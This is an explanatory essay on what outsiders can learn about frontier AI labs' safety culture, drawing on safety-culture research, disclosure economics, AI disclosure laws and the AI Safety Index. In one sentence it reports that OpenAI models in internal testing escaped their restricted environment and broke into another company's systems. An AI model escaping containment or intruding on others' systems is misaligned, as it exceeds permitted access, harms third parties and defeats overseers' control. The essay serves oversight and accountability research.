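# What outsiders can learn about an AI lab's safety culture from published documents and from access to its work

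## What safety culture is and what an outsider can see of it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with its other aims. The term began in nuclear power and later spread to aviation and other hazardous industries. People now also use it in debates about frontier AI labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can learn about a lab's safety culture by reading what it publishes or by getting access to watch its work, question staff and read internal records.

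Published safety reports may look alike even when labs respond differently to a failed test. In a hypothetical case, two labs publish equally thorough reports on their new models, with the same tests and similar scores. At Lab A, the model failed a test for dangerous capabilities a week before launch, and managers delayed the launch until engineers had repaired a safeguard. At Lab B, the model failed the same test, but the team decided the test was too strict, revised the score, and launched on time. Lab B was not necessarily wrong, because tests do have faults that need correcting. An outsider would want to know whether the team would have looked for a fault if the model had passed.

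Reasoning similar to Lab B's preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how engineers had recorded erosion of the rocket's O-ring seals for years, while every safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Pressure from a slipping schedule reversed the burden of proof, and by the eve of the launch the engineers who urged delay had to show that flying was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues conclude that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster, and they argue that AI labs are drifting now. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively. All three are disasters, so they show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. An organisation that has had no disaster keeps such records to itself,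 which makes drift there harder for outsiders to see.

### From Chernobyl to a definition

The term "safety culture" was coined in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by INSAG, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) advisory group of nuclear safety experts. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The group recognised that this was hard to check because attitudes are intangible, so an assessor has to infer them from what they produce. In one of its examples, managers talk openly with staff about a reactor restart that is delayed for safety reasons, and everyone learns that safety comes first. The group also held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and it expected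 organisations to respond to its list of good practices with "But this is what we do already".

Outsiders wrote the 1986 report, relying on what insiders showed them. Soviet authorities presented their account in Vienna that August and laid almost all the blame on the operators. When the IAEA group revised its findings in 1992, it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, including faulty control rods, and to weak regulation. It also accepted that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA printed as an annex, found that people in the Soviet programme had recognised some of the design defects by early June 1986 and that the papers for Vienna left them out. Reading the Soviet regulations would not have helped the outsiders much either, because many of the requirements of a safety culture seem to have existed in those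 regulations, which nobody enforced.

Later definitions differ on whether the term implies approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation* defines a positive safety culture as shared values, actions and behaviours that demonstrate "a commitment to safety over competing goals and demands". In 2000 the Dutch safety researcher Frank Guldenmund defined safety culture neutrally, as those aspects of an organisation's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour related to increasing or decreasing risk. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) adopt his definition. Under it, every lab has a safety culture, good or bad, and the useful question is which aim the lab puts first when two conflict.

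*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from older disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component with a predictable effect on risk. Culture determines which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, but people still have to take them. For example, Lab B may well have a form for objecting to a launch, but its culture determines whether a junior engineer would think of filing it the night before.

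### Climate, performance and the safety of a model

Safety climate is what staff say about safety at one moment. Zohar's influential 1980 definition, quoted by Griffin and Curcuruto, describes it as the unified set of beliefs that workers hold about safety in their organisation. Mearns and Flin (1999), in *Assessing the state of organizational safety*, call climate a "snapshot", typically taken by questionnaire, and culture a more complex and enduring trait. If a lab's staff express great confidence in its safety work, the lab may have a strong culture, or it may only have had few problems in recent months.

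Safety performance is the record of accidents, near misses and failed safeguards. The IAEA group expected performance to reflect culture "in the long term", which is of limited help with AI labs because none is much more than a decade old. Over a shorter period, a clean record can mislead. Every NASA shuttle flight before *Challenger* had returned safely, and that record contributed to the accident by making the risk seem lower than it was.

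A model's safety is a property of the product. It depends on how the model behaves in tests and in use, and on how well its safeguards hold. A careful lab can release a model with a flaw that nobody yet knew how to find, and a careless lab can release a safe one by luck. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error to judge a whole organisation's risk by testing one component in isolation. Risk also depends on computing hardware and governance, and a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

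### Schein's three levels

Guldenmund and the IAEA both build on a model by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), Schein sorts the elements of a culture by how visible they are to an observer.

Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as the building, the stories people tell, organisation charts, everyday behaviour and even a published list of values. In an AI lab they would include the safety report on a new model, the launch checklist and the chat channel where staff post odd model behaviour. Artefacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example of pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Maya built as both tombs and temples. A two-hundred-page safety report could likewise come from real care or from legal caution, and an observer who guesses will tend to read their own assumptions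 into it. Someone used to formal workplaces, for instance, may see a relaxed office as inefficient.

Stated values (Schein's word is "espoused") are what members say they believe and what leaders say ought to happen. An example would be "We will delay a release if the safeguards are not ready." Some stated values guide behaviour, while others are aspirations or rationalisations. Hewlett-Packard promoted consensus and teamwork as "The HP Way", yet engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

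Underlying assumptions are beliefs that people have stopped noticing. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) gives examples from its own field, such as the beliefs that carelessness causes accidents, that people must take risks to hit their targets, and that safety can always improve. People in an AI lab might assume that when a model fails a test, the test is probably flawed, or that a competitor will release the same capability next month anyway. Schein holds that assumptions grow out of success. When a solution keeps working, people stop treating it as a hypothesis and take it for granted. A lab that has overruled several warnings without visible harm could come to assume in the same way that warnings mean little.

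Asking staff to name their assumptions reveals little. Guldenmund (2010) points out in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* that the core of a culture is hidden even from the people who hold it, and becomes visible mainly by contrast with another culture. The IAEA guidance suggests looking for places where behaviour contradicts a stated value. If managers call safety a priority but employees take risks to meet production targets, some unspoken belief is influencing behaviour, and the observer can look for it by investigating the contradiction.

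### What labs publish

Most public evidence about a lab's safety work comes from a few kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and reports the tests the lab ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. A risk report is an argument, with evidence, that the risk from the lab's models is at a stated level.

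Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a safety framework that also governs the company's risk reports, including their timing, contents and redactions, how the company selects external reviewers, and what access those reviewers get. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and revises it often. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Some disclosure is required by law. Illinois, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to hire an outside auditor every year.

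In Schein's scheme, such a document is an artefact, and the promises in it are stated values. Raters can easily read more into them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 per cent for "a strong risk culture" because its framework contained a passage about embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The passage is good evidence that somebody at the company thought it worth writing, but it does not show how the engineers work.

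### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

Guldenmund matches research methods to Schein's levels of culture. Documents and observation yield artefacts, while questionnaires and interviews yield stated values. No method collects assumptions directly, so researchers have to infer them from the artefacts and stated values. The table applies this matching to the ways an outsider can study an AI lab.

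| Form of access | What the observer sees | Who controls it | Level it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Selected test results, policies, arguments about risk | The company, within the law | Artefacts and stated values |
| Questionnaires | What staff say about safety at one moment | The survey's designers, and the company where it must let them in | Stated values |
| Confidential review | Non-public evidence behind a safety claim | The company supplies the material; a non-disclosure agreement limits what the reviewer may repeat | Artefacts and stated values, with some chance to compare them |
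| Interviews | Reasons, recollections, disagreements | The company, where it grants access to staff; each employee decides how frank to be | Stated values, with hints of assumptions |
| Embedded assessment | Live systems, internal records, staff at work | Both sides, under terms they negotiate | Artefacts, including behaviour, and evidence about assumptions |
| Long-term observation | Many decisions, some of them under pressure | The company can end the stay; the observer chooses what to record | Assumptions, by inference |

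These methods are ordered by depth, but a deeper method is not always more reliable. An anonymous questionnaire, for example, can bring out a complaint that nobody would voice in an interview.

The main problem with public documents is what they omit. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Someone reading only Lab B's public documents might therefore never learn that it rescored a test.

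Questionnaires reach many people quickly, but the answers need interpreting. In one of Guldenmund's studies, communication about safety scored higher than anything else on the questionnaire, but interviews revealed that the workers had meant that there was too much talk about safety and they were fed up with it.

A confidential review lets an outside expert read internal evidence under a non-disclosure agreement and report whether it supports the company's claim. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and whether anything is published. Some companies have given up part of that control. Since April 2026, for example, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request external reviews of risk reports and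 approve the choice of reviewers. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

Interviews let the outsider ask staff why they act as they do. The IAEA group proposed asking plant staff whether they follow procedures strictly "even when quicker methods are available". Similarly, an interviewer might ask a lab's staff to describe the last launch that was delayed for a safety reason. A specific story is harder to come up with on the spot than a statement of principle, though interviewees still tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

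In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with what Charnock and colleagues call employee-like access, meaning access comparable to that of staff who do similar risk work. Evaluators can read agent logs and incident reports, attend meetings and message engineers. This lets them compare what the company has told them with what they observe. Staff may also mention in conversation a concern that they have never raised with management. The evaluation organisation METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more. The company still controls most of the arrangements, from the scope of the work to the laptops. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the company to have a narrow right to redact sensitive information and the evaluators to have editorial control,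 so that the company cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Long-term observation is the slowest method, but it is the only one that shows the same people deciding the same kind of question many times. Schein writes that the meanings of artefacts "gradually become clear" to an observer who lives in the group long enough. However, people may behave differently when someone is watching, and an observer who becomes too involved can lose objectivity. Guldenmund adds that another researcher might have inferred different assumptions from the same organisation. He suggests treating the result as a theory and testing it by working out a situation in which the supposed assumption would have to affect what people do, then checking whether it does. An observer who suspects that Lab B assumes a failed test is a faulty test should write that down, then see whether the assumption holds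 the next time a test fails close to a launch.

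## How much a disclosure or an inside look should change a belief

An outsider can learn about a lab's culture from an observation only if that observation is more probable under one kind of culture than under another. If careful and careless labs all publish a safety report with every model, publishing one is no evidence either way. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the culture is strong, divided by its probability if the culture is weak. An outsider who thinks strong and weak cultures are equally likely starts from odds of 1 to 1. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that the culture is strong. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

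In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) defined one observation as more favourable than another if it would leave every reader who was not already certain more optimistic than the other would. He proved that this happens exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher. Two people who disagree about how safe a lab is can therefore still agree on which observation would be better news, provided they agree on how probable each observation is under each culture.

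Those probabilities are harder to judge when the company chooses what outsiders see. A reader then has to consider what the company left out as well as what it published.

### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the problem with a seller who has a closed box of apples. The box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie. If the seller gives no number, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three" on the label. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller foresees this reasoning and states the true number.

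With several labs, the same reasoning applies step by step. Suppose five labs take an outside test and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each lab knows its own score and can publish it or keep quiet. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each lab has the average score, 3. The labs with 4 and 5 gain by publishing, so they do. The average among the silent labs is now 2, so the lab with 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the lab with 2 publishes too, and readers can infer that the last silent lab scored 1. Economists call this unravelling.

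Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also found a second possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. He set it aside because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. But customers who never open a system card behave much like the buyer who ignores every report, and they give a lab no reason to put bad news in one.

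If the theory is taken literally, outsiders should assume the worst about every gap in a lab's documents. If a report does not mention what managers did after a failed test, readers should conclude that the managers rescored it, as Lab B did. This would be unfair to many labs, because the theory depends on conditions that AI labs only partly meet.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

The reader has to know that the company has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his model is extreme in this respect, since the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but would not help competitors. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

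Suppose that, besides the five labs that scored 1 to 5, another five never took the test, and readers cannot tell which labs did. The untested labs would score 3 on average. If the labs with 1 and 2 keep quiet, seven labs are silent, and their average is 18 divided by 7, or about 2.6. Both low scorers then look better than they are, so they stay silent, while the labs with 3, 4 and 5 still publish. Unravelling stops partway because the low scorers can hide among labs that have nothing to report. An outsider who reads a system card often cannot tell whether the lab skipped a test or ran it and disliked the result. A lab could remove much of this doubt by publishing its list of tests before it runs them.

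Disclosure can also hurt the lab that makes it. If publishing does as much harm as losing one point of reputation, a lab with a score of 2 gains nothing by separating itself from a lab with a score of 1. In *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) review the costs that economists usually assume and find several of them small today, because electronic communication is cheap and firms already produce most of the information for internal use. Protecting trade secrets can be a good reason to withhold some facts, such as the stage of a patent application, but it is a poor reason to withhold earnings. Similarly, an AI lab has a good reason to leave out details of how a model helped with a cyberattack, since they could help attackers. Publishing the number of launches it delayed last year seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

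Some claims cannot be checked. Grossman assumed that buyers could verify every statement at no cost, as they can by counting apples. His counterexample is a doctor who announces "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Nobody can test this claim because it does not specify what "best" means, and a precise account of the doctor's skill might take four years of medical training to follow. Edmans and colleagues similarly distinguish hard information, which is quantitative and verifiable, from soft information, which is not, such as the quality of a company's culture. A firm therefore cannot publish the quality of its culture as credibly as it can publish its earnings. When a lab does not prove that its culture is strong, the omission means little, because a lab with an excellent culture could not prove it on paper either.

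Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer should then assume that each missing item is no better than the worst one reported. If a lab ran twenty tests and its summary has room for five, readers should assume that the other fifteen results are no better than the weakest of the five. A longer report does not fully solve the problem, because the lab still decides which results go in the summary and which go in an appendix near the end.

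Laws that require disclosure limit a company's discretion over what it reveals but don't eliminate it. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, compares them to speed limits, which some drivers ignore. US securities law already forbids companies to mislead investors by omitting important facts, yet regulators and investors keep bringing cases against companies that did. In Dye's model, a firm weighs the benefit of hiding a fact against the chance of being caught and the penalty. Heavier damages sometimes make firms hide more, because investors who expect compensation will pay more for the shares of a silent firm. That result depends on how US courts compensate shareholders, so it may not carry over to AI disclosure laws, but the basic trade-off probably does. A reader should therefore ask how likely the regulator is to discover an omission before treating a required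 report as complete.

### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Even where all the conditions hold, unravelling works only if readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round of their game, a sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so they could not mistake silence for ignorance.

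In theory, a receiver who gets no number should guess 1, while one who ignored the sender's motives would guess 3, the average. Senders in the experiment revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender stayed silent. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders who expected higher guesses after silence withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate.

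Players were not sceptical enough of silent senders when they did not repeatedly learn what those senders had held back. People who read AI companies' safety reports are in a similar position, since they seldom learn what a lab left out. An experimental number game cannot show how sceptical a regulator or a safety researcher would be. But it does suggest that a lab's silence depends partly on its audience, because labs would have more reason to fill gaps in their reports if readers marked them down for those gaps.

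### When effort moves to what outsiders can see

Publication can also change how the lab works, although the discussion so far has treated the lab's culture as fixed and considered only what the lab chooses to reveal about it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that others measure and reward. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get higher scores but less teaching of anything the test leaves out. When an important task is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the rewards for every task than to reward only the measurable ones.

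Edmans and colleagues apply this reasoning to disclosure, using a model in which a manager can invest in something valuable that investors can't see, at the risk of lower reported earnings. The more weight investors put on published earnings, the less the manager invests. The manager invests efficiently if investors see everything or nothing, but underinvests if they see only the earnings. When Google went public, it declined to publish earnings forecasts, saying that such targets would encourage short-term thinking. In a survey that Edmans and colleagues cite, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet an earnings target.

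For an AI lab, the equivalent of earnings might be its scores on published safety tests or its place in a ranking of safety frameworks. The equivalent of invisible investment might be the hours a senior engineer spends following up a junior colleague's vague worry. If outsiders reward only scores and rankings, a lab has reason to cut those hours. Its published scores could then rise while the culture they were meant to reflect gets worse. This is a reason to be cautious about rankings, but it isn't evidence that any lab has done this.

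A lab can also improve its documents without changing its work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how this happens in a 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because outsiders see them as signs of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they help with the work. Following them to the letter might hinder the work, so the organisation lets its daily practice differ from its formal structure. Sociologists call this decoupling. It need not involve deceit, since managers may sincerely believe in a procedure that their staff quietly work around.

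Meyer and Rowan also argued that decoupled organisations avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap between policy and practice, and ask people to rely on good faith instead. If that is right, a decoupled lab will produce much the same documents as a careful one but will be more reluctant to let outsiders watch. Even a safety framework written for show can have some effect, because the lab may have to hire people to administer it, and some of them may take it seriously.

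### Signals that cost something

A lab can make a claim believable by doing something that a less careful lab would find too expensive. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, which Milgrom summarises, talented workers get degrees to show employers that they are talented. The degree works as a signal because it is harder for less talented workers to earn one. A two-hundred-page safety report takes money and staff time, but a careless lab can spend both as easily as a careful one, so the expense does not separate the two.

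A delayed launch is a better signal. When Lab A held back its model to repair a safeguard, it lost revenue, as any lab would have, but it also avoided a risk that its managers cared about. Managers who cared less would have had less reason to delay. The signal is still imperfect because outsiders cannot easily tell why a launch was late, and a lab could describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety decision. Letting evaluators in and leaving them free to publish distinguishes careful labs from careless ones more directly. Both kinds of lab give up staff time, but evaluators are more likely to find something embarrassing at a careless lab.

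Grossman suggests warranties as another way to handle quality that nobody can verify. A buyer cannot inspect how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Similarly, an AI company could agree in advance to pay a large penalty if a specified kind of incident occurred. The idea works less well for the worst risks, because no company could compensate people for harm that exceeded everything it owned. Grossman also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas an AI incident may depend on users and attackers too.

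Costly signals matter less if someone can check a company's claims directly. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, noted that many economists treated managers' announcements as worthless without a costly signal. He replied that managers get much of their private information by reading and drafting budgets. An auditor can compare an announcement with those budgets. AI labs have similar records, such as launch minutes and incident logs. An evaluator with access to the minutes could often verify a lab's account of a delayed launch, which outsiders without access cannot do.

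### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a strong safety culture. A lab with a strong culture has a 90% chance of publishing a thorough safety report, and a lab with a weak culture has a 60% chance, because customers and regulators expect one. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 90 strong labs and 60 weak ones would publish a thorough report. Strong labs make up 90 of those 150, so a thorough report raises the outsider's belief that the lab's culture is strong to 60%. Only 10 of the 50 labs that don't publish one are strong, so the absence of a thorough report lowers the belief to 20%.

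The missing report moves the belief three times as far as the published one, because people expect a thorough report and few careful labs would fail to produce one. If rankings then push the weak labs to improve their documents, so that 85 of them publish a thorough report, a published report raises the belief only to 51% and a missing one lowers it only to 40%.

Later reports from the same lab add little unless something has changed, such as a failed test shortly before a launch. A lab that published a thorough report last year will probably publish another this year whatever its culture, since it already has the template and the staff. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the belief from 50% to 88%, but five reports from the same lab are not independent, so they should raise it by less.

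Now suppose evaluators work inside each lab and judge how it treats risk overall. They reach a favourable finding in 70 of the 100 strong labs and 20 of the 100 weak ones. They err in both directions, since they may arrive in a bad month or meet only the most careful team. A favourable finding still raises the belief that a lab is strong to 78%, because 70 of the 90 labs that receive one are strong. An unfavourable finding lowers it to 27%.

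Those figures apply to someone who knows what the evaluators found, but the public has only their report. Suppose the companies remove half of all unfavourable findings before publication, without leaving a trace. Each report that loses its unfavourable finding then looks like a favourable one. The table shows what the public can conclude under different rules.

| What the public sees | Strong labs, out of 100 | Weak labs, out of 100 | Belief that the culture is strong |
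|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report, nothing removed | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Unfavourable report, nothing removed | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Report that looks favourable, after companies secretly removed half of the unfavourable findings | 85 | 60 | 59% |
| Favourable report without a flag, where companies must flag removals | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Report with a flag, where companies must flag removals | 15 | 40 | 27% |

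If the lab can secretly remove material from a report based on months of inside access, that report supports a belief of 59%, slightly less than the 60% that the lab's own thorough report supported. The evaluators learned just as much as before, but the public cannot tell a good result from an edited one. Requiring labs to flag each removal restores the value of reports with nothing removed, even though the public still cannot read what labs took out of the others.

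Better access cannot make up for the secret removal of unfavourable findings. Suppose evaluators examined 100 strong labs and 100 weak ones and judged every lab correctly. If companies secretly removed half of the unfavourable findings, all 100 strong labs and 50 weak ones would have reports that looked favourable, so such a report could raise the belief that a lab is strong to no more than 67%. In general, if companies secretly remove a fraction *r* of the unfavourable findings, the likelihood ratio of a report that looks favourable cannot exceed 1/*r*. The public would learn more from fallible evaluators who had to flag every removal. Reporting rules therefore matter as much as depth of access.

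Readers learn less from a flag if companies also remove harmless material. If companies redact one in five favourable reports to protect genuine secrets, the flagged group contains 29 strong labs and 44 weak ones, and a flag lowers the belief only to 40%. A favourable report without a flag still supports a belief of 78%. The weaker signal from flags is one reason to keep the grounds for redaction narrow, or to have the evaluators state whether a removal affected their conclusion.

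### When a company can withdraw without telling anyone

A right to withdraw from an assessment lets a company keep an unfavourable report from being published, whereas secret editing lets it make the report look good. Suppose companies cannot edit reports but cancel half of the unfavourable ones. The reports that are published are still as informative as they would be without cancellations. Seventy strong labs and twenty weak ones publish a favourable report, so a favourable report still raises the belief that a lab is strong to 78%, and an unfavourable one still lowers it to 27%.

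How much the public can learn from a missing report depends on whether it knew to expect one. If it knows that all 200 labs hosted an assessment, the missing reports belong to 15 strong labs and 40 weak ones. The belief that a lab without a report is strong falls to 27%, the same as after an unfavourable report, so the company gains nothing by cancelling. If only 20 labs of each kind host an assessment and none announces it, the labs without a report are the 80 of each kind that never hosted one, plus 3 strong and 8 weak labs that cancelled. An outsider who sees no report should then lower the belief only from 50% to 49%. Even if companies cancelled every unfavourable report, it would fall only to 47%.

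Outsiders cannot tell a cancelled assessment from one that never took place, which is the same problem that Dye identified in 1985. The example assumes that strong and weak labs are equally willing to host evaluators. If strong labs are more willing, the absence of a report is a somewhat worse sign. The example also assumes that evaluators write the same report whether or not the company can cancel it, although they might soften a finding to keep the company from withdrawing. Publicly announcing each assessment when it starts would solve the problem of missing reports, because outsiders would know which labs to expect one from.

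## What AI companies publish and the ratings built on it

A missing document is a bad sign only if outsiders had reason to expect it, and laws now give them reason to expect some. By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had adopted disclosure rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of the duties concern models and their documentation, but a few concern how a company treats employees who raise safety concerns, which reflects its safety culture more directly.

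### What the law requires

The table shows how three of these laws stood in December 2026. New York's law is similar to California's.

| Law | Status | Duties about models and documents | Duties about organisational practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state | Run an anonymous channel for safety concerns; do not retaliate against staff who use it or go to the authorities |
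| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; penalties set to start in August 2026 | Document models for the regulator; publish a summary of training data | Under the Code, maintain a healthy risk culture |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; staff protections start in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance |

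The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's rating of nine AI companies, summarises the legal protections for staff who raise concerns in California and Illinois. The two states' protections are nearly the same. Covered employees may tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees who report a concern through the company's internal channel must get monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. How a lab handles such reports would be good evidence of its culture, but the updates go to the employee, so the public can see little more than that a channel exists.

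An auditor with access to the records could check whether the channel works. Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins in 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that weighed the fine against the cost of disclosure, as firms do in Dye's model, might find it cheaper to hide a serious problem unless it also feared for its reputation.

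The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy once a year and posting the policy where they can find it. A company could do both with a yearly email and a web page. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that seven of the 13 companies studied had signed the full Code, xAI had signed part of it, and five, including Meta, had not signed. The Index also points out that the Act requires little public disclosure. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document for the regulator.

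### What companies publish by choice

Some companies publish more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies and found that only Anthropic published both its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and a detailed description of how the model should behave. OpenAI published only the description, and xAI published only some of its prompts. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy.

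Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are subject to California's law, so having a framework now reveals almost nothing about their cultures. The frameworks' rules on who can stop a launch are more informative. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers could not work out which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and they found that xAI's framework gave nobody clear authority to decide. If a framework doesn't settle who decides, the answer may depend on who is present when a test fails. A clear rule is better evidence, but it describes only formal authority. Leaders might always follow the advice of a group they can override, or a group might be too afraid to use its veto.

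### The AI Safety Index

The institute's July 2026 edition used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Its staff gathered company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey.

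Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, choosing how to weight the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and every other company scored below 1. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

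A high score could come from good conduct or from good documents. The institute does not sort its indicators into these two groups, but readers can use its definitions to estimate how many belong in each.

| What earns the credit | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A document, a signature or a public statement | 16 | Contents of the safety framework, publication of system prompts, signing the EU Code |
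| What the company does | 13 | Testing for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders test before release, responding to incidents |
| How the product performs | 7 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, protection of user data |
| The company's legal structure | 1 | Binding commitments to put safety above profit |

Someone else might classify a few of these indicators differently. For example, the indicator on monitoring AI systems inside the company counts here as conduct, but much of the evidence for it is plans. A company gets credit on one of the 16 document indicators for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. A company could treat risk carefully without doing either.

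Only one indicator directly covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear. If reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, this one would be one twenty-fourth of the overall score. A company that improved from an F to an A on it would then gain only 0.17 points, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

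The evidence for that indicator is also thin. The institute's idea of good practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It lists no such survey for any of the nine companies and relies mostly on lawsuits, press reports and public departures. It found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some of its reviewers saw nothing to evaluate there, while others noted the lack of reported retaliation in the companies' favour. A company might have no reported incidents because it treats dissenters well, because they are afraid to speak, or because few journalists cover it.

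The institute examined whistleblowing policies much more closely, scoring each from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google scored this high because it described its policy in the survey, though the public cannot read the full policy. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems worked, for instance by tracking how many reports were anonymous and whether the people who made them faced retaliation. The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some companies may keep such figures privately. Even so, outsiders can learn a good deal about how these companies are supposed to handle complaints, but not how many complaints led to a change.

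A company's conduct can differ widely from its written policy, as it did at Meta. The company's whistleblowing policy scored nearly five out of ten, and its staff training on whistleblowing earned full marks. But reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir.

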